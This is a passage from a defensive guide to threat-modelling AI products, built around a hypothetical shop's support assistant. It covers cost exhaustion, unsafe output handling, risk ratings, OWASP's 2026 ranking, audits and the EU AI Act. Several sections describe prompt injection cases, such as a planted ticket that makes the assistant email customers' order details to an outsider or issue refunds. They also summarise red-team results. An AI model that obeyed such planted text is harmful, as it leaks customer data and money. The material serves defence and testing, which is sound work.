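Resource exhaustion means using so much of a product's computing power or budget that it becomes slow, unavailable or too expensive to run. The OWASP AI Exchange tells every provider to protect against it, however they answer its questions about which other threats apply. NIST's index lists a similar attack only under predictive AI, so a provider of a generative AI product who relied on the index could miss it, although Vassilev and colleagues include increased computation in their diagram of attacks on generative AI.

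Limiting the number of messages doesn't limit the cost, because an attacker can send much longer ones. Suppose a supplier charges two dollars per million input tokens. A normal request of 2,000 tokens costs 0.4 cents, but an attacker's message of 200,000 tokens costs 40 cents. At 60 messages an hour, a normal account would cost 24 cents and the attacker's would cost 24 dollars. With 100 accounts, the attacker could cost the product's provider 2,400 dollars an hour without exceeding the message limit.

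Invicti reports that OWASP now recommends spending caps, cost controls that account for token use, and circuit breakers that stop a runaway agent. Tools and long reasoning make the problem worse because one message can set off many steps. The support assistant's server calls the model again after every tool call, so the shop should also limit tool calls per message.

Unsafe output handling means other software treats the model's output as code or commands without checking it. This threat applies whenever output reaches a browser, a database, a shell or any other program that can act on it. Invicti notes that OWASP's entry now includes both displays that automatically load external images and terminals, where hidden control characters in the output can change how the screen behaves.

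This can happen without prompt injection. A customer could ask the support assistant to explain a line of code, and the model might repeat the line in its reply. If an employee later opens the conversation in a log viewer that treats replies as part of the web page, the code could run in the employee's browser. The shop has to fix the log viewer, since the model's reply was appropriate.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* recommends checking that a model's output has the expected format, making any code in it harmless before display, and never running it automatically. The coding agent has to run commands, so its provider can't follow that last recommendation and must depend more on a sandbox, narrow permissions and approval for serious commands.

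### What the law might mean by "model flaws"

The last category in Article 15(5), "model flaws", is the hardest to turn into a row. Nolte and colleagues point out that a flaw in software usually means a programming mistake, whereas the other attacks on the Act's list exploit normal properties of a working model. They suggest reading "model flaws" as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, and they ask standards bodies to define the term. A draft European standard on the subject, *prEN 18282*, repeats the phrase unchanged in its scope, as published by iTeh Standards.

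They also propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by asking if it would disappear when the model is replaced with a program that follows fixed rules. If the shop replaced its assistant with a menu of buttons, instructions planted in a ticket would have no effect, so that vulnerability is specific to AI. But the order lookup would still accept any customer's order number, so that is an ordinary software weakness.

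The test could help a provider match its entries to the Act, but the provider shouldn't use it to decide what goes into the threat model. The shop's planned limit on order lookups would fix an ordinary software weakness, yet it would do more to limit the damage from a manipulated model than most controls designed for AI.

A provider of a high-risk system should add a row for model flaws and note how it interprets the term. Other providers can use the row for known weaknesses in their model and for false answers that nobody caused on purpose. Those answers fall outside the four classes unless they lead to a harmful action.

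The extra rows look like this for the four products:

| | Plain chatbot | Support assistant | Coding agent | Letter-drafting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Excluded: it makes no decisions about people or content | Add with the ticket filter | Add if a classifier approves its commands | Excluded: it doesn't sort or score anything |
| Resource exhaustion | Add: anyone can run up the bill | Add: long messages and repeated tool calls cost money | Add: the agent may repeat a failing command all night | Add: one clinic's requests can slow down the others |
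| Unsafe output handling | Excluded while the page displays plain text | Add: browsers display Markdown, and staff read the logs | Add: the shell runs the model's output | Excluded while the editor displays plain text |
| Model flaws and false answers | Add: a visitor may ask whether a plant is poisonous | Add: the shop may have to honour a false policy | Add: the agent may write insecure code | Add: a draft may give the wrong dose |

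The team should revisit the questions after choosing controls, because a control can create new exposures. For example, the shop might add a second model to check replies before customers receive them. That model would process the same untrusted text as the first, and it might come from a supplier not yet in the system description.

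## Rating each threat and tying it to a control and a test

The support assistant now has entries under all four attack classes and extra rows for threats such as resource exhaustion. The shop can't deal with every threat at once, so it rates each one to decide which to address first. It then has to test whether the controls it chose work.

### Likelihood and impact

Likelihood is the chance that a threat causes harm within a stated period, and impact is how much harm it would cause. People disagree about what "high" means, so the shop defines its levels before rating anything:

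| Level | Likelihood within a year | Impact of one incident |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 5% | Under 1,000 dollars, and no personal details exposed |
| Medium | 5% to 50% | 1,000 to 20,000 dollars, or one customer's details exposed |
| High | Above 50% | Over 20,000 dollars, or several customers' details exposed |

The shop decides not to release a new version while any entry has high impact and medium or high likelihood. Some teams turn the levels into numbers and multiply them, but then a frequent nuisance (3 × 1) gets the same score as a rare disaster (1 × 3).

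Each entry has two ratings, one without controls and one that counts only the controls that have passed their tests. If the ratings are far apart, the shop is relying heavily on those controls and should test them often.

It helps to think about impact first. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in OWASP's 2026 list with entry points in the outer ring, features that worsen an attack in the middle ring and impacts at the centre. Attacks move inwards through the rings, but defenders start with the impacts they can't accept and plan outwards. Eric concludes that there is no standard order for fixing the ten risks. The shop decides that its worst outcome would be a leak of many customers' addresses, so it starts there.

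Several kinds of evidence can support a rating:

| Evidence | What it supports | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | Who is able to attack | It doesn't show how many people would bother |
| The shop's own logs | How often people try | They go back 30 days, and staff may not recognise every attempt |
| Attack tests | How often an attempt works | The result depends on the tester's skill and number of tries |
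| Public incident records | What has gone wrong elsewhere | They don't count failed attempts or unreported incidents |
| Permissions and limits in code | The most harm an attack could do | The limits may not work |

The likelihood of harm depends on how many people attack the product and how often each one tries, as well as on how often attempts succeed. A 3% success rate in a test therefore doesn't mean a 3% likelihood of harm.

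### OWASP's vote and its incident records

Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks on its language model list by practitioners' judgement alone. For that year's edition, it collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Software classifiers found 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort. The practitioners' vote still counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the vote.

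Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten if ranked on incidents alone. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) places it twelfth. Misinformation, meaning false answers that look credible, came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list.

Some summaries of the list get this wrong. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the software company Superblocks, describes prompt injection and data disclosure as the "highest-incidence risks by a wide margin". The incident data contradict this claim, so a team that copied it into its threat model would be misreporting the data.

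OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection exploits in public databases to a "defense effect". *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes OWASP as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count partly reflects how much companies spend on protection, and it would rise if they stopped.

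Others, such as chasepd in *prompt injection is overrated*, think the risk is overrated. chasepd still accepts that a model that rejects 99.9% of attempts would fail once in a thousand. The incident data would fit this view if few attackers found injection worth the effort, or if successful injections rarely did serious harm.

OWASP's explanation holds only if defences work against the attackers companies actually face. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, though with more computing power than most attackers have. Schulhoff, who ran a contest that collected over 600,000 attacks, is harsher about the whole field in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*: "No one understands AI Security". If the defences are this weak, they can explain the low count only if most real attackers give up much sooner than the testers did.

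The interests of the people behind the list matter too. Steve Wilson, who co-led it, is also chief AI officer at a security company (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...*).

The records may also undercount injection. A company may never notice that a planted email caused its data to be copied. If it does notice and reports the incident as a data leak, a classifier could label it only as a leak and miss the injection that caused it.

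A larger pile of incident reports wouldn't settle the dispute, because nobody knows how many attempts or exposed products lie behind them. Other evidence could:

- Similar products with different defences: If OWASP is right, the poorly defended ones should suffer many more successful injections. If the risk is overrated, both groups should suffer few.
- Blocked attempts: A large number of serious attempts in companies' logs would support OWASP. If the logs contained little except people playing around, that would support the sceptics.
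- Decoys: A researcher could put an undefended assistant online with fake customer records and see whether anyone tries to steal them.
- The causes of recorded leaks: If many of them began with planted instructions, the low rank for injection is partly a result of how OWASP sorted the incidents.

Until someone collects this evidence, the shop shouldn't rate injection high just because it tops the list, or low just because it ranks twelfth among recorded incidents. Both ranks describe the whole industry, while the shop's exposure depends on who can write its tickets and what its tools allow.

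The misinformation result should also affect the ratings. Mend.io, another security company, argues in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that practitioners think mainly about attackers, while the most expensive failures don't involve one. The claim about practitioners is plausible, but OWASP's records count incidents, so they can't show which failures cost the most. The shop should still check that it hasn't rated false answers low merely because nobody causes them on purpose.

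### What happens after many attempts

Suppose each attempt to inject the assistant succeeds with probability *p*, so it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a *p* of 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table gives rounded results for other values:

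| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a new model is ten times harder to inject, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. Against a model that rejects 99.9% of attempts, an attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance of success, which takes less than 12 hours at one message a minute.

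The formula also shows that a clean test result is limited evidence. If a tester's 100 attempts all fail, *p* could still be 3%, because at that rate 100 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time.

Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because attackers learn. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, reports that attackers increasingly map a system's logic, tool descriptions and guardrails before they attack. Their early messages may have no chance of causing harm but make later ones more likely to succeed. In the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, attacking agents that shared notes beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 tries. If every try had the same chance of success, we would expect them to succeed in about 26 scenarios within 320 tries. They succeeded in 34, although chance could explain some of the difference.

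Once a customer finds wording that works, they can reuse it or post it online, and the next attempt may be almost certain to succeed. Other links between attempts help the shop. Sending the same failed message 100 times is closer to one attempt than to 100, because the model will probably respond similarly each time. The shop can also suspend an account after several suspicious messages.

The formula is therefore a poor forecast of when an attack will succeed, and is more useful as a warning against treating a small percentage as zero.

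### The most the shop can lose on refunds

The shop can work out an upper limit on its loss without knowing *p* by assuming that every attempt succeeds and calculating how much the refund tool would still pay out.

At present, an attacker who obtained one 200-dollar refund a minute could take 96,000 dollars in eight hours overnight (480 × 200), and nothing would stop the total from rising after that.

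Under the planned limits, each customer can receive at most 50 dollars a day without approval, and unapproved refunds to all customers can't exceed 2,000 dollars a day. If an attacker uses *a* accounts on *d* calendar days, the loss is at most:

*d* × the smaller of 50*a* and 2,000 dollars

One account could take 50 dollars a day, so 40 accounts would reach the daily cap of 2,000 dollars. After that, the loss would grow only if the attack lasted more days. Suppose the payments lead checks the refund total at nine every morning and can switch the tool off. An attack that starts after Monday's check could take 2,000 dollars that day and another 2,000 between midnight and nine on Tuesday, for a total of 4,000 dollars. If nobody checks at weekends, an attack that starts after Friday's check could take 8,000 dollars by Monday morning.

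Either amount would count as a medium impact on the shop's scale, down from the current rating of high. The payments lead can compare the two amounts to decide whether weekend checks are worth the trouble.

These figures assume that the tool enforces the cap. If two requests arrive together and the tool checks the day's total before recording either, it could pay both and exceed the cap. A tester should send 20 requests at once when only one more fits under the cap. The calculation also leaves out refunds that an employee approves by mistake.

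Personal data need a different limit, set as a number of records. The planned change to the order lookup will limit each session to one customer's orders. Dave Hayes, a vice president at FusionAuth, told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". A customer whose address leaked might still consider it a breach, but the shop would have one person to notify instead of thousands.

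### From a threat to an accepted risk

A rating alone doesn't give anyone something to test. For that, an entry has to connect eight things:

1. Threat: who does what, by which route and with what result.
2. Control: the measure that interrupts those events, and the step where it does so.
3. Test: an action that would cause the harm if the control were missing.
4. Pass criterion: the outcome that counts as a pass, which the team writes down before the test.
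5. Result: what happened, on what date and with which versions.
6. Owner: the person who keeps the control working.
7. Residual risk: what can still go wrong when the control works.
8. Acceptance: the named person who accepts that risk, and for how long.

A planted ticket is a good example because OWASP's entry on prompt injection includes one. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) quotes the entry's warning about text in a "low-privilege but trusted channel", such as a support ticket, that makes a model act with privileges the attacker lacks.

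Suppose the shop has built its planned limit on the email tool. Here is a complete row for that control, next to a vague one for the same threat. The shop and the people are invented.

| Part | Vague row | Complete row |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Prompt injection | An outsider emails a ticket that contains instructions. Customers' questions retrieve it, and the assistant emails their order details to the outsider |
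| Rating without the control | High | Likelihood medium: anyone can create a ticket, but staff have found no attempts in the logs. Impact high: the ticket could affect many customers |
| Control | Guardrails | The server sends email only to the signed-in customer's confirmed address, whatever address the model's output contains (step 7) |
| Test | Penetration test | Skip the model and give the server 24 prepared email calls, each with an outside address as the recipient, copy or blind copy |
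| Pass criterion | No serious findings | None of the 24 calls sends a message to an outside address |
| Result | Passed | 1 December 2026, server build 211: failed, because the tool accepted copy addresses. 3 December, build 212: passed |
| Owner | Security team | Ian Marsh, assistant team lead |
| Residual risk | Low | Someone who has broken into a customer's email account could read the details. Likelihood low, impact medium |
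| Accepted by | Management | Ruth Keller, head of customer service, until 1 June 2027 |

If an outsider received a customer's address tomorrow, everything in the vague row would still be true, because the shop did have guardrails and a penetration test did find nothing serious. The same event would contradict either the test result in the complete row or its claim that the server ignores other addresses, so the team would know where to look. An auditor could also repeat that test.

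The failed result stays in the row after the repair, as evidence that the test can detect a missing control and as a reminder to the next developer to check copy addresses. The row covers only email, so data theft through an image needs its own row.

Ruth Keller, rather than Ian Marsh, accepts the risk because Marsh would be judging his own work. Whoever accepts a risk also needs the authority to reject it, in this case by delaying the release or paying for another control.

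The ticket filter needs a different pass criterion because it will miss some attacks. The shop could require that an adaptive attacker with 150 tries succeed in no more than four of 40 scenarios. If the team doesn't set that limit beforehand, it may become willing to accept six successful attacks as the release date approaches.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, doubts that checks before release can secure an agent. He told ReversingLabs that an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather companies detect failures quickly, find the cause and adapt the system.

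This is a serious objection to any row whose only evidence is that a model behaved well in a test. It matters less for the email row, where the server's code chooses the address whatever the model produces. Faster detection would help with refunds, though, because stopping an attack a day sooner reduces the shop's possible loss by up to 2,000 dollars.

### Changes that reopen an entry

The result in the complete row applies to server build 212. Six kinds of change should make the shop look at its entries again:

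| Change | Why old results may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model may follow text that the old one ignored, or fill in tool calls differently | Attack tests on the model, and the tests of every tool |
| New prompt | The wording may weaken an instruction or reveal a secret | Attack tests, and the check for secrets in the prompt |
| New data source | Different people can now write text that reaches the model | The questions behind the applicability table, and the tests of search permissions |
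| New tool | An injection that could only change a reply may now cause an action | The tool inventory, and every exclusion that relied on the tool's absence |
| Wider permission | The same attack can reach more money or data | Impact ratings, loss limits and acceptances |
| New supplier | The shop's assumptions about logs, deletion and notice came from the old contract | The assumptions, and the requests for evidence |

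Superblocks recommends repeating tests after a new tool, data source or model version. It doesn't mention changes to permissions, which are easy to overlook because every test may still pass. Suppose the shop raises its daily refund cap from 2,000 to 15,000 dollars for the Christmas rush. The tool enforces the new cap, but an attack that lasts from Monday into Tuesday morning could now cost 30,000 dollars instead of 4,000. That raises the impact from medium to high, and nobody has accepted a loss of that size.

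When the shop switches to a new model, it can't reuse the old model's attack success rate, even if the new model does better on general benchmarks. The email test doesn't use the model, so its result should hold as long as the server reads tool calls the same way. If the new model uses a different tool call format and a developer rewrites that part of the server, the shop has to run the email test again.

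Results can also go out of date even when nothing in the product has changed. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are improving at detecting them. Kurakin and colleagues' results also depended heavily on which model ran the attack. The shop therefore repeats its adaptive tests every six months, using the strongest attacker it can afford. It also reopens an entry after an incident or when someone finds a false assumption in it.

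People will forget some of this, so the shop automates part of it. Each result lists the versions of the model, prompt and server tested, and the tools and permissions. When any of these differs from the running product, a script changes the result from "passed" to "needs review". The tool tests take seconds and can run after every change. An adaptive attack test may take days, so the assistant team lead can skip it when the only change is a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt, and writes the reason in the version history.

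## How much threat models miss, by hand and with AI tools

The shop can only rate and test the threats that someone has written down. When researchers compare threat models with lists of known threats, they usually find gaps in the threat models, whether people or language models wrote them.

### Precision and recall

Suppose a product has ten real threats and a team writes five entries. Four describe real threats, and the fifth describes an attack that couldn't happen.

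- Precision is the share of the entries that are correct: 4 out of 5, or 80%.
- Recall is the share of the real threats that the team found: 4 out of 10, or 40%.

A team can often raise its recall by listing every threat it can think of, but then more of the entries will be wrong. Reviewers can check precision by going through the entries one at a time. Recall is much harder to check because the missing threats aren't in the document.

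### What 57 students found and missed

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured STRIDE's precision and recall in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. They studied 57 computer science master's students, who worked in teams over three successive years of a course. In the first two years, ten teams analysed an online newspaper publishing system that had no security controls yet. The teams followed Microsoft's process, searched its catalogue for specific threats and wrote up the ones that applied. Two security experts marked the results.

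The average team found 21 correct threats, added 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. In the third year, four new teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls:

| | No security controls | Login and access controls |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |
| Working hours per team | 25 | 74 |
| Correct threats per hour, not counting the write-up | 1.8 | 0.5 |

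Results varied widely between teams. One of the first ten teams found 53 threats and missed only 2, though it also wrote 15 incorrect entries, the most of any team. Another found 8 and missed 52. Half of the ten teams found at most a quarter of the threats.

Teams that spent longer didn't reliably find more threats. The students rated the steps as easy or normal, and most seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them, so an easy session doesn't show that a provider's list is complete.

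### From ordinary software to AI products

We can't use these percentages to predict how much the shop will miss. The participants were beginners, as were most of those in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), a later study of the same method. The experts also counted a threat as missed only if it was in Microsoft's catalogue, which predates products built on language models. Recall might have been even lower if measured against every possible threat.

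Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in an AI product. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, they applied three methods designed for AI to a small company's product, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with an earlier edition of OWASP's list of ten risks, nine of which were relevant to the product.

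None of the methods identified supply chain weaknesses, unsafe output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leaks or misinformation. One also missed prompt injection, even though the product reads email from outside the company. The researchers counted only clear matches, so a looser standard might have produced a few more. But a team using any of these methods on the support assistant would have had to identify the double refund on its own.

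Threats that arise between components, such as the planted-ticket attack on the support assistant, are also easy to miss. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) describes student projects that missed such threats. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) summarises an experiment in which teams that applied STRIDE to each interaction did better than teams that applied it to each element of the diagram.

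### Language models that draft threat models

A language model can read a system description and produce a list of threats in minutes. How good the list looks depends heavily on what researchers compare it with.

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), Adamov, Fucci and colleagues compared two threat modelling tools on two applications whose developers had deliberately included security flaws, 70 in total. They gave diagrams and descriptions to their own tool, built on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's older tool, which has no language model. The threats their tool listed covered 65 of the flaws, and Microsoft's covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in an AI customer support feature.

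The score of 65 combines two runs on one of the applications, and using only the best single run would have given 61. Adamov and colleagues didn't count false positives, so their results show the tool's recall but not how many irrelevant threats a person would have to read.

Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *ACSE-Eval*, tested six models on 100 cloud systems for which security engineers had written reference threat models. The best recall depended on how specific the answer had to be:

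| What the model had to name | Best recall |
|---|---|
| STRIDE category | 98.7% |
| Category on OWASP's list of web application risks | 90.0% |
| Technique in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary systems | 49.9% |
| Code for the exact type of software weakness | 39.1% |

A high first score is easy to get because STRIDE has only six categories. A program that printed all six for every system would score 100%. The shop needs the detail that the lower rows measure, because a developer can't tell from "information disclosure" which search to restrict.

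*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts. The tools were especially poor at finding the expert-level threats, and prompt wording affected the results about as much as the choice of language model.

The reference lists have gaps too. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models produced some plausible threats that weren't on the list, which a strict marker would have counted as errors.

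Some studies test only whether a model can put a given threat in the right STRIDE category. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best of five commercial models reached 72% accuracy on threats to 5G mobile networks. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight small open models on six 5G threats. Neither a larger model nor extra training on security or telecoms text made the answers reliable. For the shop, a wrong label is a smaller problem than a missing threat, because someone can still read the entry and correct it.

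Newer models outperform most of those in these tests, so current tools may well find more threats. They still depend on an accurate description of the product.

### OWASP's Threat Advisor and what it can't know

Interview tools try to get that description through questions. ReversingLabs describes one, OWASP's Threat Advisor, a free assistant that runs on Google's NotebookLM. The user describes an AI system and answers follow-up questions, and the assistant suggests relevant threats, their risks and possible controls. It draws on more than 300 pages of OWASP guidance that many teams would never read.

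This makes it useful for a small company with no security staff. It can raise a subject nobody had considered, such as whether outsiders can write the documents a model retrieves, and a team can finish the interview in one sitting.

But the assistant "can only reason about what it's told", as Seemant Sehgal, head of the security company BreachLock, puts it. Suppose the assistant asks which orders the model can reach, and the shop's developer answers, "Only the customer's own." The developer believes this because the website works that way. The assistant can't discover that the service account can read every order, so it may leave out the most important threat.

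Jeff Williams, who founded OWASP, suggests giving the assistant access to the company's code and technical documents. Those could show how the order lookup works, but they might not show which permissions someone set by hand in a cloud account, whether employees read refund requests before approving them, or how large a loss the shop could survive.

Language models can also give different answers after slight changes in wording (Shostack + Friends, *Appsec Roundup*, 2025). Joshua Marpet of the security company Finite State therefore recommends asking the same question in several ways.

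A polished answer can hide these problems. Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* criticises a threat model that Claude wrote for a sample web application. Claude's list of assets mixed things worth protecting with ways to attack them, yet it was "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". Shostack sells training in threat modelling, but the post reproduces Claude's output, so anyone can check the criticism.

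The shop can get more from such a tool by writing its own list first and comparing the two. Suppose the team finds 8 real threats and the tool finds 10, with 4 on both lists. The team found 4 of the tool's 10, which suggests that it finds about 40% of real threats and that there are about 20 in total (8 ÷ 0.4). Together the lists contain 14 different threats, so about 6 would still be missing. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent. In practice, both will tend to include the obvious threats and miss the obscure ones, so the number missing is probably higher.

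### More action sequences than anyone can list

A more basic objection is that nobody can list everything an agent might do. An agent with 10 tools that makes five calls in a row has 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences of calls. Reviewing one a minute for eight hours a day would take about 208 days, and adding a sixth call would make it take ten times as long.

Even this count leaves out the details in each call. With just 20 possible sets of details per tool, such as different order numbers, there would be 200 choices at each step and 320 billion sequences.

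Published lists of attacks are also incomplete. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) extracted 507 types of attack on language models from 932 papers. None of the six sets of tests it checked covered any of the 27 types that disrupt a service.

One reply is that a threat model can list the boundaries that data and commands cross and the worst effect each tool permits, and leave sequences of calls to limits that software enforces at run time. Ten tools then need ten rows, however many calls the agent makes. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) takes a similar approach to a healthcare assistant, treating every flow across eight security boundaries as a possible attack route.

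The reply works well for the shop's refunds, because the daily cap applies whatever order the calls come in.

It works less well when one tool can change something that another tool's limit depends on. Suppose the shop adds a tool that updates a customer's confirmed email address. The tool's worst effect, considered alone, seems to be that a customer stops receiving emails. But a planted instruction could make the assistant change the address to an attacker's, look up the customer's order and email the details to the new "confirmed" address, all without any call exceeding its limit.

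The team can look for such combinations without listing every sequence. For each limit, it writes down the data the limit relies on and checks which tools can change that data. With 10 tools and 10 limits, that takes 100 checks. Many longer chains are made of the same links, so the team can trace them from one limit to the next. In this example, the team would find the problem and make the server wait until the customer confirms the change from the old address.

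Even so, the team may not know everything a limit relies on. For the coding agent with a shell, the worst permitted effect is anything the developer could do, which is too broad to be useful unless a sandbox narrows it. A cap on refunds also doesn't stop the model from giving a customer the wrong returns policy. The reply is therefore enough only for effects that software can measure and block, such as payments, deleted records and emails to outsiders.

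A provider can make a product safer with an incomplete list of threats, but it has to admit that the list is incomplete. A report published by the Dutch cyber security centre, NCSC (2025), describes the aim as software that is "secure enough" for its purpose and for the risks its owners will accept.

### Are the lists just for show?

Developers often complain that threat modelling produces checklists that people fill in for appearance's sake. Shostack + Friends agree that developers will be right to call it a waste of time if their company treats it as a "compliance checkbox". *Why PHANTOM-B?*, which promotes a rival method, argues that a general list of vulnerabilities can't show how a particular system will fail.

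*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) gives some support to the complaint. It compared two teams of professionals in the car industry. One used STRIDE and documented 27 threats, while the other used a variant that focuses on the most important risks and documented 13. Reviewers found no incorrect threats on either list, but 15 of the 27 lacked enough detail to judge, which left 12 correct threats on the longer list and 13 on the shorter one. With only two teams, the difference in detail may come from the people rather than the methods, but the result shows that the number of entries is a poor measure of quality.

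In the student study, about half of the teams' entries on repudiation, where someone does something and later denies it, were wrong. Many were too vague or described unrealistic attacks. The teams may have felt obliged to write something under every heading.

Other evidence suggests that a checklist can change which protections people ask for. Before using STRIDE, Scandariato and colleagues' third-year teams assumed that the publishing system had some kind of login. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. The study had only four teams and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the system.

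The developers in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study wanted templates, checklists, short training sessions and integration with the software they use to track their work. One said of data leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". All seven had read a report on the three methods but hadn't used them, so their answers show interest in the methods rather than results from using them.

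None of these studies followed products after release to see whether a threat model led to fewer successful attacks. Scandariato and colleagues noted that Microsoft used STRIDE on all its products but had never published figures on how effective the method was.

The shop can at least check whether its threat model has any effect by counting the entries that led someone to change the code, a permission or a test. The entry for planted tickets would count because it led the shop to restrict the search. If 30 entries have led to no changes, the team should find out whether the controls already existed or someone copied the entries from a catalogue.

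## Why auditors start from the threat model and what they check

The shop can judge whether its threat model has led to any changes, but a business partner has little reason to trust the shop's own account. The partner may ask for an audit, in which someone independent of the team compares the shop's claims with evidence.

Suppose an auditor learns that the support assistant's email tool sends only to a customer's confirmed address. This protects against an outsider who plants instructions in a ticket to get order details sent to them, but not against a thief who has already broken into the customer's email account. The auditor can't call the control adequate, or tell which tests are missing, until they know which of these attackers the shop means to stop.

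In *SAFE-AI*, a framework from MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warn that assessors who use criteria written for ordinary IT systems may fail to address threats specific to AI. An auditor who used a general checklist about passwords, encryption and updates instead of the threat model could give the shop full marks even if anyone could plant a false returns policy in its search index.

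The framework starts from threats and tracks which controls address each one in four parts of a system: its surroundings, its software platform, the model and the data. It takes the controls from NIST's existing catalogue, so assessors can keep most of their usual process.

### Where the order is a rule and where it is a custom

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, such as operating systems and network devices. The developer writes a Security Target, which sets out the product's threats, assumptions and security requirements. Evaluators assess the product against these requirements, as atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) explains, so they start with the Security Target.

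For one type of requirements document, the Common Criteria evaluation manual requires the evaluator to check each threat for security objectives that trace back to it. An objective is a short statement of how the product or its surroundings should counter a threat. If a threat has no objective, the evaluator records a fail.

To pass, the document needs both the cross-reference and a justification that meeting the objectives would remove the threat or reduce it sufficiently. The evaluator then works back from the objectives to check that each one contributes something. The shop could apply this second check to its own controls. If no entry explains why the server rejects replies over a certain length, a developer may later remove the limit without knowing what it was for.

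The Cloud Security Alliance published a looser procedure in June 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) open with the company's audit policies, and the detailed checks on threat models come later, under secure software development. There the auditor works roughly in this order:

1. Interview the engineering and security leads about the applications they build and the models they use.
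2. Check that the written development process requires threat modelling for AI risks, such as prompt injection, chained attacks and leaks through the model's output.
3. Compare the company's practices with outside guidance, such as OWASP's lists.
4. Ask for completed threat models, along with test reports, records of vulnerabilities and approvals for changes.

The auditor therefore learns about the product first and reads the threat model as one piece of evidence among several. For companies that develop models, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) adds more steps before the auditor reads any threat models. The auditor interviews staff, reads policies, and checks the company's inventory of models against its training logs, then picks a sample of models and reads their threat models. The guidelines even allow "alternative risk mitigation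 strategies" in place of threat modelling for AI.

Internal auditors, who report to a company's board, often start from something broader than a threat model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning process in which auditors start with the organisation and its risks, then list everything they could examine, and then schedule the audits. They might not consider a product's threat model until the last stage.

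Outside Common Criteria, reading the threat model first is a sensible custom, not a requirement. An auditor can start with the access records but will need the list of threats to judge what they find there.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act puts its main security duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. Article 15(5) requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The protections must suit the circumstances and the risks, and a provider can hardly show that they do without describing both.

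Article 11 and Annex IV also require the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. It covers the system's design, risk management, cybersecurity measures and changes over its lifetime. It also includes test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign. The Act doesn't mention threat models by name, but a provider that keeps one with dated results and a version history will already have much of this material.

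These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For most of the listed uses, the provider will assess its own conformity, so there may be no outside auditor unless an authority asks for the documentation later.

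Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier model developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The shop is far too small for the law to apply, but its language model supplier may be covered. If so, the shop should add the audit's results to the evidence it requests from that supplier.

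### What the standards and drafts add

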